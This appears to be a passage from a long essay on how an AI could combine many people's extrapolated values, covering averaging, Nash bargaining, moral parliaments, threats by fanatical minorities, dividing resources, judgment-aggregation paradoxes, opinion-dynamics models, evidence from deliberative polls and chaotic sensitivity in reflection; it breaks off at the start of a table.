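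If a hundred people's values have nothing in common, each person's values have a correlation of only 0.1 with the average. With s = 0.04, the correlation never falls below 0.2, but in a large population almost all of that comes from the shared part, and the average retains almost nothing of what makes Ann's values different from Ben's. If we replace s with −0.56, the correlation between Ann and Ben in the earlier example, the formula gives the 0.47 in the table for equal variances.

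The average is both short and poorly correlated, but only the poor correlation is a problem. With s = 0 and a hundred people, the average has length 0.1. This doesn't mean that the group hardly cares about anything, because the unit of a utility function is arbitrary. Multiplying the average by ten gives it length 1 without changing which option maximises it, so an AI that maximised the average would act just as decisively as one that maximised Ann's own utility function. The correlation would still be 0.1 after this rescaling.

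Suppose there are 1,000 options and utilities over them roughly follow a bell curve. The group's favourite will be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean on the group's scale. On Ann's scale, it will on average be only a tenth as far above the mean, at 0.32, which makes it better than about 63% of the options. With a correlation of 0.2, it would be better than about 74%.

No other single ranking would have a higher average correlation with people's utilities. Once a group utility function is rescaled to length 1, the mean of its correlations with all N people is its inner product with the average vector, and that product can't exceed L. A different rule can raise Ann's correlation only by lowering other people's. The figure is low because people with unrelated values are sharing one ranking. The same arithmetic applies to averaging repeated runs of one person's reflection.

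How much people lose when their utilities are averaged depends on the options. Consider the people who gave a world of paperclips 0 and the three pizza worlds 98, 99 and 100 in various orders. When the paperclip world is an option, any two people's utilities have a correlation above 0.999, so s is nearly 1 and the average suits everyone. Without it, s falls to about zero if their tastes in toppings are unrelated. An AI that had already prevented the catastrophes would be choosing among only the pizza worlds.

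## Bargaining, voting and dividing the world

People who disagree about a canteen menu usually bargain, vote or eat in different places rather than add up their utilities. Extrapolated agents could settle their disagreements in the same ways, and an AI could act on the settlement it predicts they would reach. This would avoid the need for a common scale for their utilities, but someone would still have to decide what happens if the agents don't agree. Much of the result depends on that decision.

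### The product of gains

The disagreement point is what each party to a bargain gets if they fail to agree. Write dᵢ for its utility to person i. In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the option that maximises the product of everyone's gains over the disagreement point,

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (u_N − d_N),

among the options that leave nobody worse off than disagreement would. The options include lotteries. Nash proved that only this rule meets four conditions. It never picks an option if another would be better for someone and worse for nobody. It treats people in identical positions identically. Changing the zero or unit of anyone's utilities doesn't affect the choice. Nor does removing options that the parties didn't choose, as long as the disagreement point stays the same.

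The rule needs no common scale. If we replace Ann's utilities u with a·u + b, her disagreement utility changes in the same way. The b cancels when we subtract, and every product is multiplied by the same a, so the same option still has the largest product.

In the earlier example with four options, Ann's utilities for A, B, C and D were 1, 0.05, 0 and 0, and Ben's were 0, 1, 1 and 0. Adding them up favoured B on one scale and A on another. Suppose that D is what happens if they don't agree. Option A gives Ben no gain, so the product of their gains is 0, while for B it is 0.05. A lottery that gives B with probability t and A otherwise is worth 1 − 0.95t to Ann and t to Ben, and the product is largest, at about 0.26, when t is about 0.53. So they should come close to tossing a fair coin between A and B. Listing A twice doesn't change this, nor does adding option E, which Ann rated at 0 and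 Ben at −1. But this method violates one of Harsanyi's premises, because the group now prefers a lottery to either of its prizes.

But E makes no difference only because D is still the disagreement point. If disagreement instead gives each person their worst outcome on the list, adding E lowers Ben's disagreement utility from 0 to −1, and the probability of A rises from 47% to 97%. Ben now counts as gaining from A, so he needs a much smaller chance of B as compensation.

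Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, discuss this problem for a single person who is unsure which moral theory is right. They treat the theories as the bargainers and raise each theory's gain to the power of the probability the person assigns it. They suggest looking for each party's worst outcome only among efficient options, those where no party could do better without another doing worse. In Ann and Ben's case this excludes E, and they would toss a fair coin between A and B.

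The disagreement point also determines how much power affects the outcome. Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing 100 acres, and each values land in proportion to its area. If disagreement leaves both with nothing, they get 50 acres each. If disagreement leads to a fight in which Ben would seize 60 acres, Ann would hold 20 and the rest would be ruined, he gets 70 and she gets 30. In the canteen, meat stays on the menu if they disagree. Ben already has what he wants, so Ann gets nothing unless she can offer him something else.

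### The moral parliament

Bostrom's blog post *Moral uncertainty* (2009) proposed an imaginary parliament for people who don't know which moral theory is correct. Each theory sends delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain and then vote. In his example, someone who thinks egoism is 90% likely and utilitarianism 10% likely would live mostly for herself but might give part of her income to research on threats to humanity's survival. Arbital's CEV entry borrows this parliament to protect strong minority wishes.

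With ordinary majority voting, a bloc with 51% of the delegates would have no reason to bargain. Bostrom therefore has the delegates behave as if a lottery will decide each vote, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. In fact, the option with the most votes always wins, which avoids the risk that a real lottery would pick an option hardly anyone supports.

Suppose a majority of 90 delegates and a minority of 10 disagree about twelve yes-or-no questions. The majority cares equally about all twelve. The minority gives 89 of its 100 points of concern to one question and one point to each of the others.

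| | Questions the majority wins | Points the minority gets |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 12 | 0 |
| Lottery on each question, no deal | 10.8 expected | 10 expected |
| Minority concedes eleven questions to win one | 11 | 89 |

The majority accepts the deal because eleven certain wins are better than an expected 10.8. The minority gets its way on only one question in twelve, but it keeps 89% of what it cares about, and under a majority vote it would lose all of it. Neither side has to compare its points with the other's. But the deal depends on the majority not caring much about the minority's main question. If that question mattered to the majority as much as the other eleven combined, the minority would have too little to offer.

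Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, also expect delegates to look for compromises. Their character Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Forty of her delegates care only about human welfare and favour the pie, which she would enjoy most. Thirty care about pigs but not clams, ten care about both, and twenty think it is always wrong to eat pork. Newberry and Ord think the curry would probably win, even though the largest bloc favours the pie and 50 delegates consider the linguine permissible. Nobody strongly objects to the curry, and delegates who strongly object to one of the other dishes have a reason to bargain for its removal from the lottery.

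They stipulate that the delegates don't know the lottery is fictitious. This is harder to stipulate when the delegates represent people who, after idealisation, know everything the AI knows. Delegates who shared that knowledge would realise that the largest bloc always wins, so the majority would again have no reason to bargain.

The outcome also depends on how many questions the delegates consider together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the example of Jenny, who divides her credence equally between two theories and has two choices to make. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can spend $1 million on reducing the risk of human extinction or on helping homeless people. The first theory slightly favours killing the one and strongly favours reducing extinction risk. The second slightly favours helping the homeless and strongly opposes killing. If Jenny considers the two choices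 together, Nash's rule selects letting two die and reducing extinction risk, which scores 9 on both theories on a scale from −10 to 10. If she considers them separately, under the rule she tosses a coin for each, and the expected score on both theories is 0.

Newberry and Ord's parliament has a similar problem, and separate votes can also give it circular preferences. A single vote on everything would avoid both problems. A person could hardly work out the result of such a vote, but an AI that could extrapolate everyone's values might be able to.

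### A minority that wants hell

In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Thomas Cederborg (2023) considers a parliament that holds a single vote on what the AI should do. He imagines a tiny number of fanatics who regard everyone else as heretics who deserve eternal torture. Their delegates sincerely intend to vote for the worst punishment the AI can devise unless the other delegates offer something they like better. Everyone bargains as if each vote adds to an option's chances, so the heretics' delegates will accept a lesser punishment for certain to avoid a small chance of the worst one. The lesser punishment can still be horrific if the AI can devise something far worse.

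In his 2023 note on Arbital, Yudkowsky accepts the objection and gives some figures. Suppose that 1% of people want to create hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad for its victims as heaven is good, compared with nothing. The baseline is a random dictator, meaning that a randomly chosen person decides everything. The other 99% would then expect

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01,

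which is worse than nothing. They would rather let the 1% have every resource in the universe, for any use that left everyone else at zero, than face the lottery.

In general, if a fraction q of people want hell and hell is k times as bad as heaven is good, the others do worse on average than if they got nothing whenever q is greater than 1/(1 + k). One person in a million is enough if hell is a million times as bad. A reviewer of Cederborg's post suggests a less extreme example with cake, spanking and five people, one of them a sadist. With a one-in-five chance that the sadist decides, the others would give up the cake to avoid the risk if a spanking is more than four times as bad as cake is good.

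Yudkowsky concludes that the 1% could "steal the entire future". On his figures, the others would accept this, but how much they would have to give up depends on how the parties share the gains from agreement. Suppose the parties can divide the universe's resources and use Nash's rule, with each group's gain raised to the power of its share of the population. Suppose also that the 1% value having all the resources for harmless projects at 1 and value creating hell at H. The table shows the share of resources the 1% would get.

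| If there is no agreement | H = 2 | H = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | 1% | 1% |
| Everyone keeps an equal share that nobody else can touch | 1% | 1% |
| A random dictator decides | 3% | 51% |
| Each group gets its own worst outcome | 100% | 100% |

With a random dictator, the 1% get everything once H reaches about 100, because their small chance of ruling is then worth as much to them as the whole universe. So the damage depends on how much they want hell as well as how much their victims fear it.

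Bargaining from everyone's worst outcome puts the people with the most to fear in the weakest position. Considering only efficient options doesn't help, because hell is the minority's favourite outcome and therefore efficient. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive the general condition under which a theory with very low credence determines the outcome. The condition holds when failing to agree would be terrible enough according to the more credible theory.

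If the baseline is that nothing happens without agreement, the fanatics cannot use hell as a threat in bargaining. But this baseline treats the present distribution of wealth and power as a fair starting point, and it gives everyone a veto. A fanatic who would rather have no AI than one that spares heretics would block every agreement that the heretics could accept. Giving everyone an equal protected share avoids the veto, but it assumes that people are entitled to equal shares and that we can say where one person's share ends.

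Defenders of the parliament might reply that few people would still want hell after ideal reflection. Even if so, rarity is little protection if the punishment can be made correspondingly worse, and neither coherence nor full information rules out someone like Gibbard's Caligula. A better reply is that k might be small. Suffering may be able to far outweigh happiness in humans as they are now, but people might choose to become beings for whom the two are more evenly matched. With k = 1, the 99% would expect 0.98 from the lottery and would have little reason to make concessions.

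Cederborg's remedy is to restrict which preferences count. The AI would count a preference about a person, Steve, only if the preference expresses concern for Steve's well-being or Steve would approve of counting it. The fanatics could then no longer use the prospect of torture to win concessions. Cederborg argues that any AI that does what a group wants needs a restriction like this, because otherwise billions of other people determine which preferences about Steve it adopts. However, it can be hard to decide whom a preference is about. For example, Ann's wish that Ben stop eating meat would restrict what Ben may do, but she would say it is about the animals.

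### Separate shares

Agents could divide the world among themselves instead of jointly choosing a single outcome for all of it. Ann's own ranking would then determine everything within her share, so she would give up some of the world's resources but keep the content of her values. How much she loses depends on how quickly additional resources stop mattering to her.

Suppose there are 1,000 galaxies. Ann can get 99% of what she wants from her home galaxy alone, while Ben values galaxies in proportion to their number. If they drew lots for 500 each, Ben would get half of what he could have, and Ann would have an even chance of losing her home galaxy. If Ann keeps her home galaxy and Ben takes the other 999, she gets 99% of what she could have and he gets 99.9%. In Forethought's version, people with fairly common-sense values get the Milky Way, and total utilitarians, who want as much well-being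 as possible, get all the other reachable galaxies.

Moorhouse and MacAskill list several other differences that make trade worthwhile. Some people may want planets to live on, while others want to preserve beautiful regions of space. Some may want resources soon, to help people who are alive now, while others may not mind waiting. Agents can also trade changes in behaviour, as when someone who cares about litter starts recycling in return for a neighbour's promise to stop littering. Sometimes agents needn't divide anything. If one group values bliss and another values wisdom, a society whose members are blissful and wise may almost fully satisfy both groups.

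Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* applies similar reasoning to agents too far apart to communicate. Suppose one agent cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little is left. She could reduce it further and raise her own utility by 1, or use the same opportunity to raise the utility of distant agents with other values by 100. A distant art lover may face the reverse choice in a world full of art and suffering. If they reason alike, one agent's decision to help is evidence that the other will help too, and both are better off if they do. Oesterheld proposes that all such agents maximise the same weighted sum of their utilities, with weights chosen so that everyone gains equally. Unlike Nash's rule, this requires comparing gains between agents, which he acknowledges is difficult.

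Trade achieves much less when the value each person gets from resources grows in proportion to the amount. If Ann and Ben both value galaxies in this way, and each finds the other's projects worthless, the most they can both have is half of what they want. With a hundred such people, the most they can all have is 1%. Superficially similar values can be especially hard to reconcile. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that two people who want the universe devoted to worshipping different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

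In such a case, Nash's rule doesn't favour splitting the galaxies equally over tossing a coin for all of them, because each side's expected utility is the same either way, and so is the product. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt make this point about a charity budget. Many people who are torn between two causes want to give something to each, but wouldn't be equally happy to toss a coin for the whole amount. Partly for this reason and partly because of cases like Jenny's, they tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to at least one way of adding up the theories' scores on a common scale.

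The timing of a settlement can also change it. If Nash bargaining took place today, many people might get most of what they want from goods such as food and housing, where each extra unit quickly becomes less valuable to them. Once those people are very rich, their remaining wants may grow in proportion to resources, so satisfying them would take far more. Moorhouse and MacAskill also worry that very few people might hold power when the bargaining takes place, leaving most values unrepresented, or that a majority might ban things that only a minority values highly. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. The essay's arguments led him to raise this to between 5% and 10%, so he still expects most of the possible value to be lost.

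### Caring about someone else's share

Division can't fully preserve Ann's values if they concern what happens in Ben's share. Suppose they have half the world each and Ben fills his half with factory farms. Ann would value having the whole world at 1, and any area of Ben's farms is twice as bad for her as the same area of her own land is good. Her total is 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = −0.5, so she would rather that neither of them had anything. If meat matters little to Ben, she could give him a tenth of the world in exchange for abandoning the farms, which would raise her total to 0.4. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that a minority that cares about the welfare of digital minds could make similar trades to get them better treatment, provided that the majority doesn't care much and the improvements take few resources. If Ben cares about farming as much as Ann hates it, there may be no trade that both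 would accept.

It therefore matters whether someone regards another group's way of life as bad or merely worthless. *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* contrasts people who think a great future must be recognisably human with people who hope humanity will give way to something radically different. The two groups can divide the universe if the first thinks inhuman galaxies are merely worthless, but if it thinks they are an abomination, every galaxy the second group gets makes things worse for the first.

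Offering people something to stop doing harm also gives them a reason to threaten it. Someone with no interest in farming could threaten to mistreat animals unless Ann hands over some of her land. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that threats could undo much of the benefit of trade, and they are not confident that the parties could agree on a stable legal system to prevent threats. If the harm is 100 times as bad as an ordinary use of the same resources is good, carrying out threats with 1% of all resources cancels the value of the other 99%. Unlike Cederborg's fanatics, a person who makes such a threat doesn't want the harm for its own sake, so he has no reason to threaten it if he knows that nobody will give in. An AI that knew everyone's extrapolated values could distinguish such people from fanatics and ignore their threats, but it would still need a separate reason to refuse the fanatics.

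## Reflecting separately or together

Most rules for adding up values, bargaining over them or dividing the world start with people who have already finished reflecting separately. Ann and Ben could instead agree on a joint position now and then improve it, or they could reflect together and change each other's minds. These three approaches can lead the same two people to different outcomes.

F is the aggregation rule and R, as before, is one step of reflection. If Ann and Ben reflect separately, the group's values are F(v₁\*, v₂\*). If they aggregate first, they form a single state v = F(v₁, v₂) and apply R to it until it settles. If they reflect together, each person's next state depends on both current states, so a step maps the pair (v₁, v₂) to a new pair. They may still disagree at the end, and would then need to apply F to their final states.

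Suppose three people each give animals' interests a weight between 0 and 1, and one step of reflection changes a weight v to 3v² − 2v³. Repeating this step pushes any weight above ½ towards 1 and any weight below ½ towards 0, much as a person might keep developing a view she already leans towards. Two of the people start at 0.6 and one at 0.1. If they reflect separately, they end at 1, 1 and 0, which average to 2/3. If they average their starting weights first, they get 0.43, and reflection takes that to 0.

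They could also reflect separately for a while, then meet, adopt their average and continue reflecting. If they meet after two steps, the average is 0.48 and they all end at 0, but if they meet after three, it is 0.54 and they all end at 1. The order would make no difference if every step moved each person halfway to some fixed value, because averaging before such a step gives the same result as averaging after it. But people who follow arguments where they lead are unlikely to change their values so regularly.

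### Voting on reasons or on conclusions

Combining people's views before or after they reason from them can change the result, even when the reasoning is a single step of deduction. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) discusses a court of three judges that must find a defendant liable if and only if he had a valid contract and breached it. One judge accepts both points, another only the contract, and the third only the breach. If each judge reaches a verdict and the court counts the verdicts, the defendant wins by two to one. If the court instead votes on each point and draws the conclusion from the results, he loses, because each point has a majority of two to one.

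The canteen could face the same problem. Let P be the claim that animals' suffering matters as much as similar human suffering, and Q the claim that a canteen shares responsibility for what its suppliers do. Ann, Ben and their colleague Cleo agree that the canteen should stop serving meat if and only if both claims are true.

| | P | Q | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
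| Cleo | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each person's judgments are consistent, but the majority's are not. The canteen keeps serving meat if the three reason separately and then vote on the conclusion, but stops if they vote on P and Q and then draw the conclusion from the results. Information about farms or supply chains might not resolve the inconsistency, since P and Q are both partly value judgments that people could still disagree about at their limits of reflection.

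Voting on the reasons can even produce a decision that nobody supports. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They think they should do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and they can afford the loss. Each of them rejects a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each condition wins by two votes to one, so a group that votes on the conditions and draws the conclusion from the results will make the sacrifice. This decision clearly fails the endorsement test. Voting on the conclusion avoids the problem, but the employees then have no shared reason for turning the device down.

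When a group reasons as one, its conclusions can also depend on the order of the questions. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo take their three questions in turn and treat each decision as binding. If they vote on P and then on Q, they accept both and must accept "P and Q", which gives them Ann's judgments. If they vote on P and then on "P and Q", they accept the first and reject the second, so they must reject Q, which gives them Ben's. If they start with Q and then vote on "P and Q", they get Cleo's. Whoever sets the order therefore chooses whose judgments the group adopts. List and Pettit note that political parties face this problem over time. A party that promises lower taxes in January and more defence spending in June has limited what it can consistently decide about other spending in September.

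They prove that the problem isn't limited to majority voting. Suppose a group has to judge at least P, Q, "P and Q" and the denial of "P and Q". Its rule for combining individual judgments must accept any combination of consistent individual judgments. It must also treat all people alike and all propositions alike, so that two propositions with the same supporters get the same answer. No such rule always produces group judgments that are complete and consistent and include everything that follows from them. The proof already assumes that every individual is fully consistent, so making individuals more rational won't help.

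A group can avoid inconsistency by accepting fewer conclusions. If there are k questions, it can adopt only the answers that more than (k − 1)/k of its members support. Fewer than 1/k of the members reject each adopted answer, so the people who reject at least one can't make up the whole group. Somebody therefore accepts them all, and since her judgments are consistent, so are the adopted answers. But for three questions this requires more than two-thirds support, so Ann, Ben and Cleo would decide nothing. For a thousand questions it requires more than 99.9%.

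A group can also decide in advance which propositions count as reasons and vote only on those. This works if people agree on which propositions those are, but one person's premise may be another's conclusion. Ann accepts P and Q and infers from them that the canteen should stop serving meat. Someone else might be surer that serving meat is permissible than of any principle about animals, and so reject P. Wide reflective equilibrium allows inference in both directions because it leaves everything open to revision, but a group that fixes its premises before reflecting rules out the second.

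### Why people might reflect in company

A person who reflects alone for a very long time might become quite unlike anyone who lives among other people. Yudkowsky included "had grown up farther together" in his description of CEV because he didn't want the AI to extrapolate who each of us would become if we made every decision alone in a padded cell. People will in fact influence one another, so he thinks including that influence makes the extrapolation more accurate, and he also hopes it will capture social forces that make people nicer. He concedes that social interaction is probably too complicated to predict fully, but thinks a single mind is too. In both cases, the AI would predict what it could and treat the rest as spread.

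People who reflect together can also get information from each other, like the two people who had each drawn a white ball and needed to hear each other's answers. This advantage disappears if the idealisation procedure already gives everyone all the facts. But other people still come up with arguments we wouldn't have thought of, and living with them can still change what we care about.

But people who reflect together can also change their minds for bad reasons. Ben might give up a view because Ann has found a mistake in it, but he might also give it up because she is charming or because he is tired of being the only one who holds it. Yudkowsky expects CEV to judge some social influences not worth extrapolating, such as a search for the most appealing trash-talk TV show. But the process that produces CEV's judgments is itself supposed to include social influence, so somebody has to choose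 a first list of acceptable influences. Like the visitors to the monastery, people who have spent years under those influences will probably approve of them.

One possible test is whether Ben would still change his mind if he knew exactly what had moved him. This would rule out a good deal of flattery and peer pressure, but it might not rule out enough, since someone who wants above all to fit in could know that he is conforming and be content with that. A stricter test that admitted only arguments would rule out much of what Yudkowsky wanted to include. For example, people often come to care about strangers by living next door to them, without anyone giving them a reason.

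Conformity also makes agreement harder to interpret. If a hundred people reflect separately and all come to think that factory farming is wrong, that is some evidence that the conclusion doesn't depend on accidents of personality. If they reflect together and ninety-nine of them follow the most confident member, their agreement is little more evidence than her opinion alone. A sensible compromise is for people to reflect separately first, record their views, and only then talk. This keeps their independent judgments available for comparison. Someone still has to decide when they should meet, though, and for the three people with different views about animals, that decision determined the outcome.

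### Three models of influence

In 1974, the statistician Morris DeGroot introduced the simplest model of how people influence one another, and it does not include arguments. As Wolitzky (2022) describes it in *Lecture 5*, everyone replaces their opinion in each period with a weighted average of their own opinion and their neighbours', using weights that never change.

Suppose Ann thinks 100% of the canteen's dishes should be meatless and Ben thinks none should be. In each round, Ann gives her own opinion a weight of 0.9 and Ben's 0.1. Ben gives his own opinion 0.6 and Ann's 0.4. After one round, Ann is at 90% and Ben at 40%. After two they are at 85% and 60%, and after three at 82.5% and 70%. The gap halves each time, and both approach 80%.

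To see why it is 80%, take four-fifths of Ann's opinion plus one-fifth of Ben's. If x is Ann's opinion and y is Ben's, the next round turns this total into

0.8 × (0.9x + 0.1y) + 0.2 × (0.4x + 0.6y) = 0.8x + 0.2y,

so it never changes. It starts at 80%, and once the two agree, it is simply the opinion they share. In general, if Ann gives Ben's opinion a weight of a and he gives hers a weight of b, her starting view makes up b/(a + b) of the consensus.

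Ann has more influence than Ben only because she listens less than he does. If she halved the attention she pays him, to 0.05, her share would rise to 89%. If he then halved the attention he pays her, it would fall back to 80%, and agreement would take longer. Nothing in the formula depends on who has the better reasons. Averaging their original views with equal weight would have given 50%. So joint reflection that works like this conceals an unequal aggregation rule, and Ben will endorse the result because he sincerely believes in the 80% by the end.

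DeGroot's rule also can't represent discovery, because everyone's opinion stays between the lowest and highest starting opinions. If a new argument would persuade Ann and Ben that the percentage of meatless dishes was never the important question, averaging their opinions won't lead them to that argument.

Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen changed the model in 1990 so that each round, a person's new opinion is partly the weighted average and partly her original opinion. Suppose Ann's and Ben's new opinions are each 20% their own starting view and 80% a weighted average with the same weights as before. They settle at about 87% and 53%. They have moved closer, but the remaining gap of a third of the menu is permanent, so the group still needs an aggregation rule.

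Even a slight attachment to a starting view matters if only one person has it. If Ann gives her starting view just 1% of the weight in each round and Ben gives his no weight, they both end up at 100%, where Ann began. Ben keeps moving towards Ann, and her small attachment keeps pulling her back to her starting view. This takes a long time, but an idealisation procedure might give them as long as they need.

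The anchor could be the view a person would reach by reflecting alone, rather than the view she starts with. People would then influence one another but keep some of what their own reflection had produced, and the size of the attachment would determine how much. This seems a reasonable way to combine separate and joint reflection, but the designer has to choose that size without guidance from the model.

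In a model that Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause published in 2002, people ignore anyone whose opinion is too far from their own and average the rest equally. If Ann and Ben listen only to opinions within 30 percentage points of their own, neither ever changes their opinion.

| How they influence each other | Ann ends at | Ben ends at |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights (DeGroot) | 80% | 80% |
| Both keep a 20% attachment to their starting views | 87% | 53% |
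| Only Ann keeps an attachment, of 1% | 100% | 100% |
| Each ignores views more than 30 points away | 100% | 0% |

With more people, a small change in tolerance can decide whether a group agrees. Suppose five people start at 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 100%. If they listen to views within 25 points of their own, the first two meet at 10%, the last two meet at 90%, and the middle person stays at 50%. If they listen to views within 30 points, the people at 20% and 80% also listen to the middle person and draw the outer two inwards, and after six rounds all five agree on 50%. Without the middle person, two of the others would end at 10% and two at 90% instead of 50%, even with the wider tolerance.

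### Agreeing on what the dispute is about

This matters less if people can disagree in an orderly way. Suppose the canteen could serve meat every day, on some days or never. Ann ranks never first, then some days, then every day. Ben ranks some days first, then every day, then never. Cleo ranks every day first, then never, then some days, because she thinks half measures are hypocritical. By two to one, they prefer never to some days, some days to every day, and every day to never. These majorities form a cycle, so whatever the canteen does, most of them would prefer something else.

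Now suppose Cleo comes to see the dispute as one about how much meat to serve. She still wants it every day, but she now prefers some days to never. Majorities then prefer some days to each of the other options, so the cycle is gone. All three people keep their original first choices, which still differ.

Their rankings are now single-peaked, meaning that the options can be arranged along a line so that everyone has a favourite and likes the other options less the further they are from it in either direction. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that if an odd number of people have such rankings, the median person's favourite beats every alternative in a majority vote. The group needs no common scale of utilities, and Arrow's impossibility result doesn't apply because the group no longer has to handle every possible combination of rankings. But the vote, like any rule based only on rankings,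 ignores how much anyone cares.

A similar kind of order solves the problem with P and Q. List (2002) proves in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* that a condition called unidimensional alignment avoids the paradox. People meet it if they can stand in a row so that, for every proposition, all those who accept it are on one side of all those who reject it. Ann, Ben and Cleo can't do this with the judgments in the table. If Cleo also rejected Q, they could stand in the order Ann, Ben, Cleo, and the majority would accept P, reject Q and reject "P and Q". These are Ben's judgments, and they are consistent. But the votes on all three propositions would still split two to one, so the group would be no closer to unanimity.

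Talking might therefore make aggregation easier without making people agree on the answers. They would only have to agree on what the dispute is about, which List calls meta-agreement. In a discussion of energy policy, for example, people might learn that coal is cheap but dirty, that gas is cleaner but costs more, and that wind is cleaner still and costs even more. They might then see the options as lying on a line from cheapest to cleanest, and each person would pick a point on it.

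### Evidence from deliberation

List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) tested this idea in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, using data from nine deliberative polls. In a deliberative poll, researchers interview a random sample of the public, send them balanced briefing materials and invite them to a weekend of discussion. Participants talk in small groups with neutral moderators and question experts who disagree with each other, then answer the original questions again. Participants in the nine polls ranked options on thirteen issues, including electricity supply in Texas and whether Australia should become a republic.

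For each issue, the researchers found the line that fitted the most people's rankings and calculated the share of participants it fitted. They also measured agreement on the answer as the chance that two randomly chosen people had the same first choice. If talking simply produced consensus, both figures should have risen.

| | Same first choice, before and after | Rankings that fit one line, before and after |
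|---|---|---|
| Average of all 13 issues | 41% → 37% | 51% → 61% |
| Sharing property-tax revenue between towns around New Haven | 32% → 31% | 52% → 80% |
| Australia's head of state | 39% → 47% | 83% → 78% |

After deliberating, people on average agreed less about the answer, but a larger share of their rankings fitted one line. The New Haven tax question is the clearest case. The Australian poll went the other way. Support for a president appointed by parliament rose from about a fifth of first choices to nearly two-thirds, while the share of rankings that fitted one line fell slightly, though the fall was small enough to be chance.

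The gains came almost entirely from issues that the public had not already discussed at length. On the ten less prominent issues, the share of people whose rankings fitted one line rose by 13 percentage points on average, while on the three prominent ones it hardly changed. List and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that public debate has already given people a shared picture of a prominent issue. Their prediction also suggests that most of the improvement from long reflection might come early.

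On eight of the thirteen issues, the weekend's deliberation also changed which option could beat every other in a majority vote. An AI that aggregated these people's values on the Friday would often have chosen an option that most of them would have voted against on the Sunday.

It is harder to tell how much of this depended on being with other participants. An experiment within the New Haven poll gives some reason to think that people learned more at the sessions than they would have by reading the briefing at home. Half the groups discussed the local airport first and tax revenue second, and the other half did the reverse. Everyone had received the briefing materials beforehand, yet most or all of each half's gain on the tax question came in the period when that half discussed it. However, the sessions included both questions to experts and conversation with other participants, and the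 experiment doesn't separate their effects.

People's rankings may also have come to fit one line because they copied politicians they trusted. To check, List and colleagues compared participants who scored well on factual questions at the end with those who scored badly. The share whose rankings fitted one line rose by 15 points among the better informed and by 5 points among the rest. On the three prominent issues, it rose by 8 points among the better informed and fell by 11 among the rest. This counts against simple copying but isn't conclusive, because people weren't randomly assigned to learn more, and those who did may have differed in other ways.

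In other deliberative polls, participants have moved much closer to agreement on the answers themselves. *Can deliberation save democracy?* (Bzdek, 2026) describes America in One Room, a 2019 event that brought 523 Americans to Dallas, drawing on a book by James Fishkin, who developed the method. Republican support for forcing undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries fell from 79% to 40%. Among Democrats, support for a government bond for every newborn child fell from 62% to 21% after they considered the cost. Democrats and Republicans moved closer together on 22 of the 26 most partisan proposals, and 19 of these shifts were statistically significant.

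These changes are far too large to be due to chance, but they are changes in party averages. When 79% of Republicans supported the immigration proposal, two picked at random had a 67% chance of agreeing about it. At 40% support, the chance was 52%. So Republicans as a group moved towards the other party while becoming more divided among themselves. Whether the new pattern is easier to aggregate depends on how people's answers to different questions are related, which party averages don't show.

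A control group can show whether an event like this caused the changes. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, a poll held in October 2025, had 202 participants from across the United States and 273 people in its control group. To find out what discussion adds, researchers would need a further group who read the same materials and heard the same experts without talking to one another. Comparing that group with the participants would come closest to the choice between reflecting separately and reflecting together.

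Even then, a weekend with trained moderators is a favourable setting. The moderators made sure that everyone took part and no one dominated, which in DeGroot's terms kept the weights from becoming too unequal. An extrapolation of how people would actually have grown up together would preserve the advantages of loud, charismatic and stubborn people unless someone decided to leave those advantages out.

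A group can also come to agree on what a dispute is about because someone gives up a concern that the others dismissed. Suppose most people in the energy discussion see it as a choice between cost and the environment, with gas between coal and wind on the line. One participant puts coal first, wind second and gas last, because the gas would come from a country she doesn't trust. Her ranking doesn't fit the line. If the others persuade her that the supply is safe, she has learned something. But she might instead stop mentioning her worry because everyone else thinks it is beside the point, and after a while stop caring. Her new ranking would fit the line in both cases, so the share of rankings that fit one line would rise by the same amount.

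## When small differences grow during reflection

The three people weighing animals' interests all ended at 0 if they met after two steps of reflection, and at 1 if they met after three. One person's reflection might depend just as much on small things, such as which of two books she opens first. If so, there may be several answers, or none, to what Ann would value after ideal reflection, even before anyone tries to combine her values with Ben's.

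### From one millionth to the whole range

A process has sensitive dependence on its starting point if small differences at the start grow exponentially. The Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the average rate at which they grow. If two trajectories start a tiny distance d apart, then after n steps the distance between them is roughly

d × e^(λn),

for as long as it remains small. Gaps grow if λ is positive and shrink if it is negative. A process is chaotic if λ is positive and the state also stays within fixed bounds. The bounds matter because a sum of money that doubles every year has a positive exponent too, and nobody has trouble predicting it.

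The logistic map is a simple example. It takes a number x between 0 and 1 and replaces it at each step with 4x(1 − x). We can think of x as the weight someone gives to equality over liberty, though nobody claims that people revise their values by this formula. A step stretches small gaps about fourfold when x is near 0 or 1 and squeezes them when x is near ½. To find the average, write x as sin²θ. Then

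4x(1 − x) = 4 sin²θ cos²θ = sin²(2θ),

so each step simply doubles the angle θ, and doubles any small gap between two angles as well. The Lyapunov exponent is therefore ln 2, or about 0.69. Since twenty doublings multiply a gap by slightly more than a million, a difference of one millionth should fill the whole range in about 20 steps.

| Step | Starting at 0.300000 | Starting at 0.300001 | Gap |
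|---|---|---|---|
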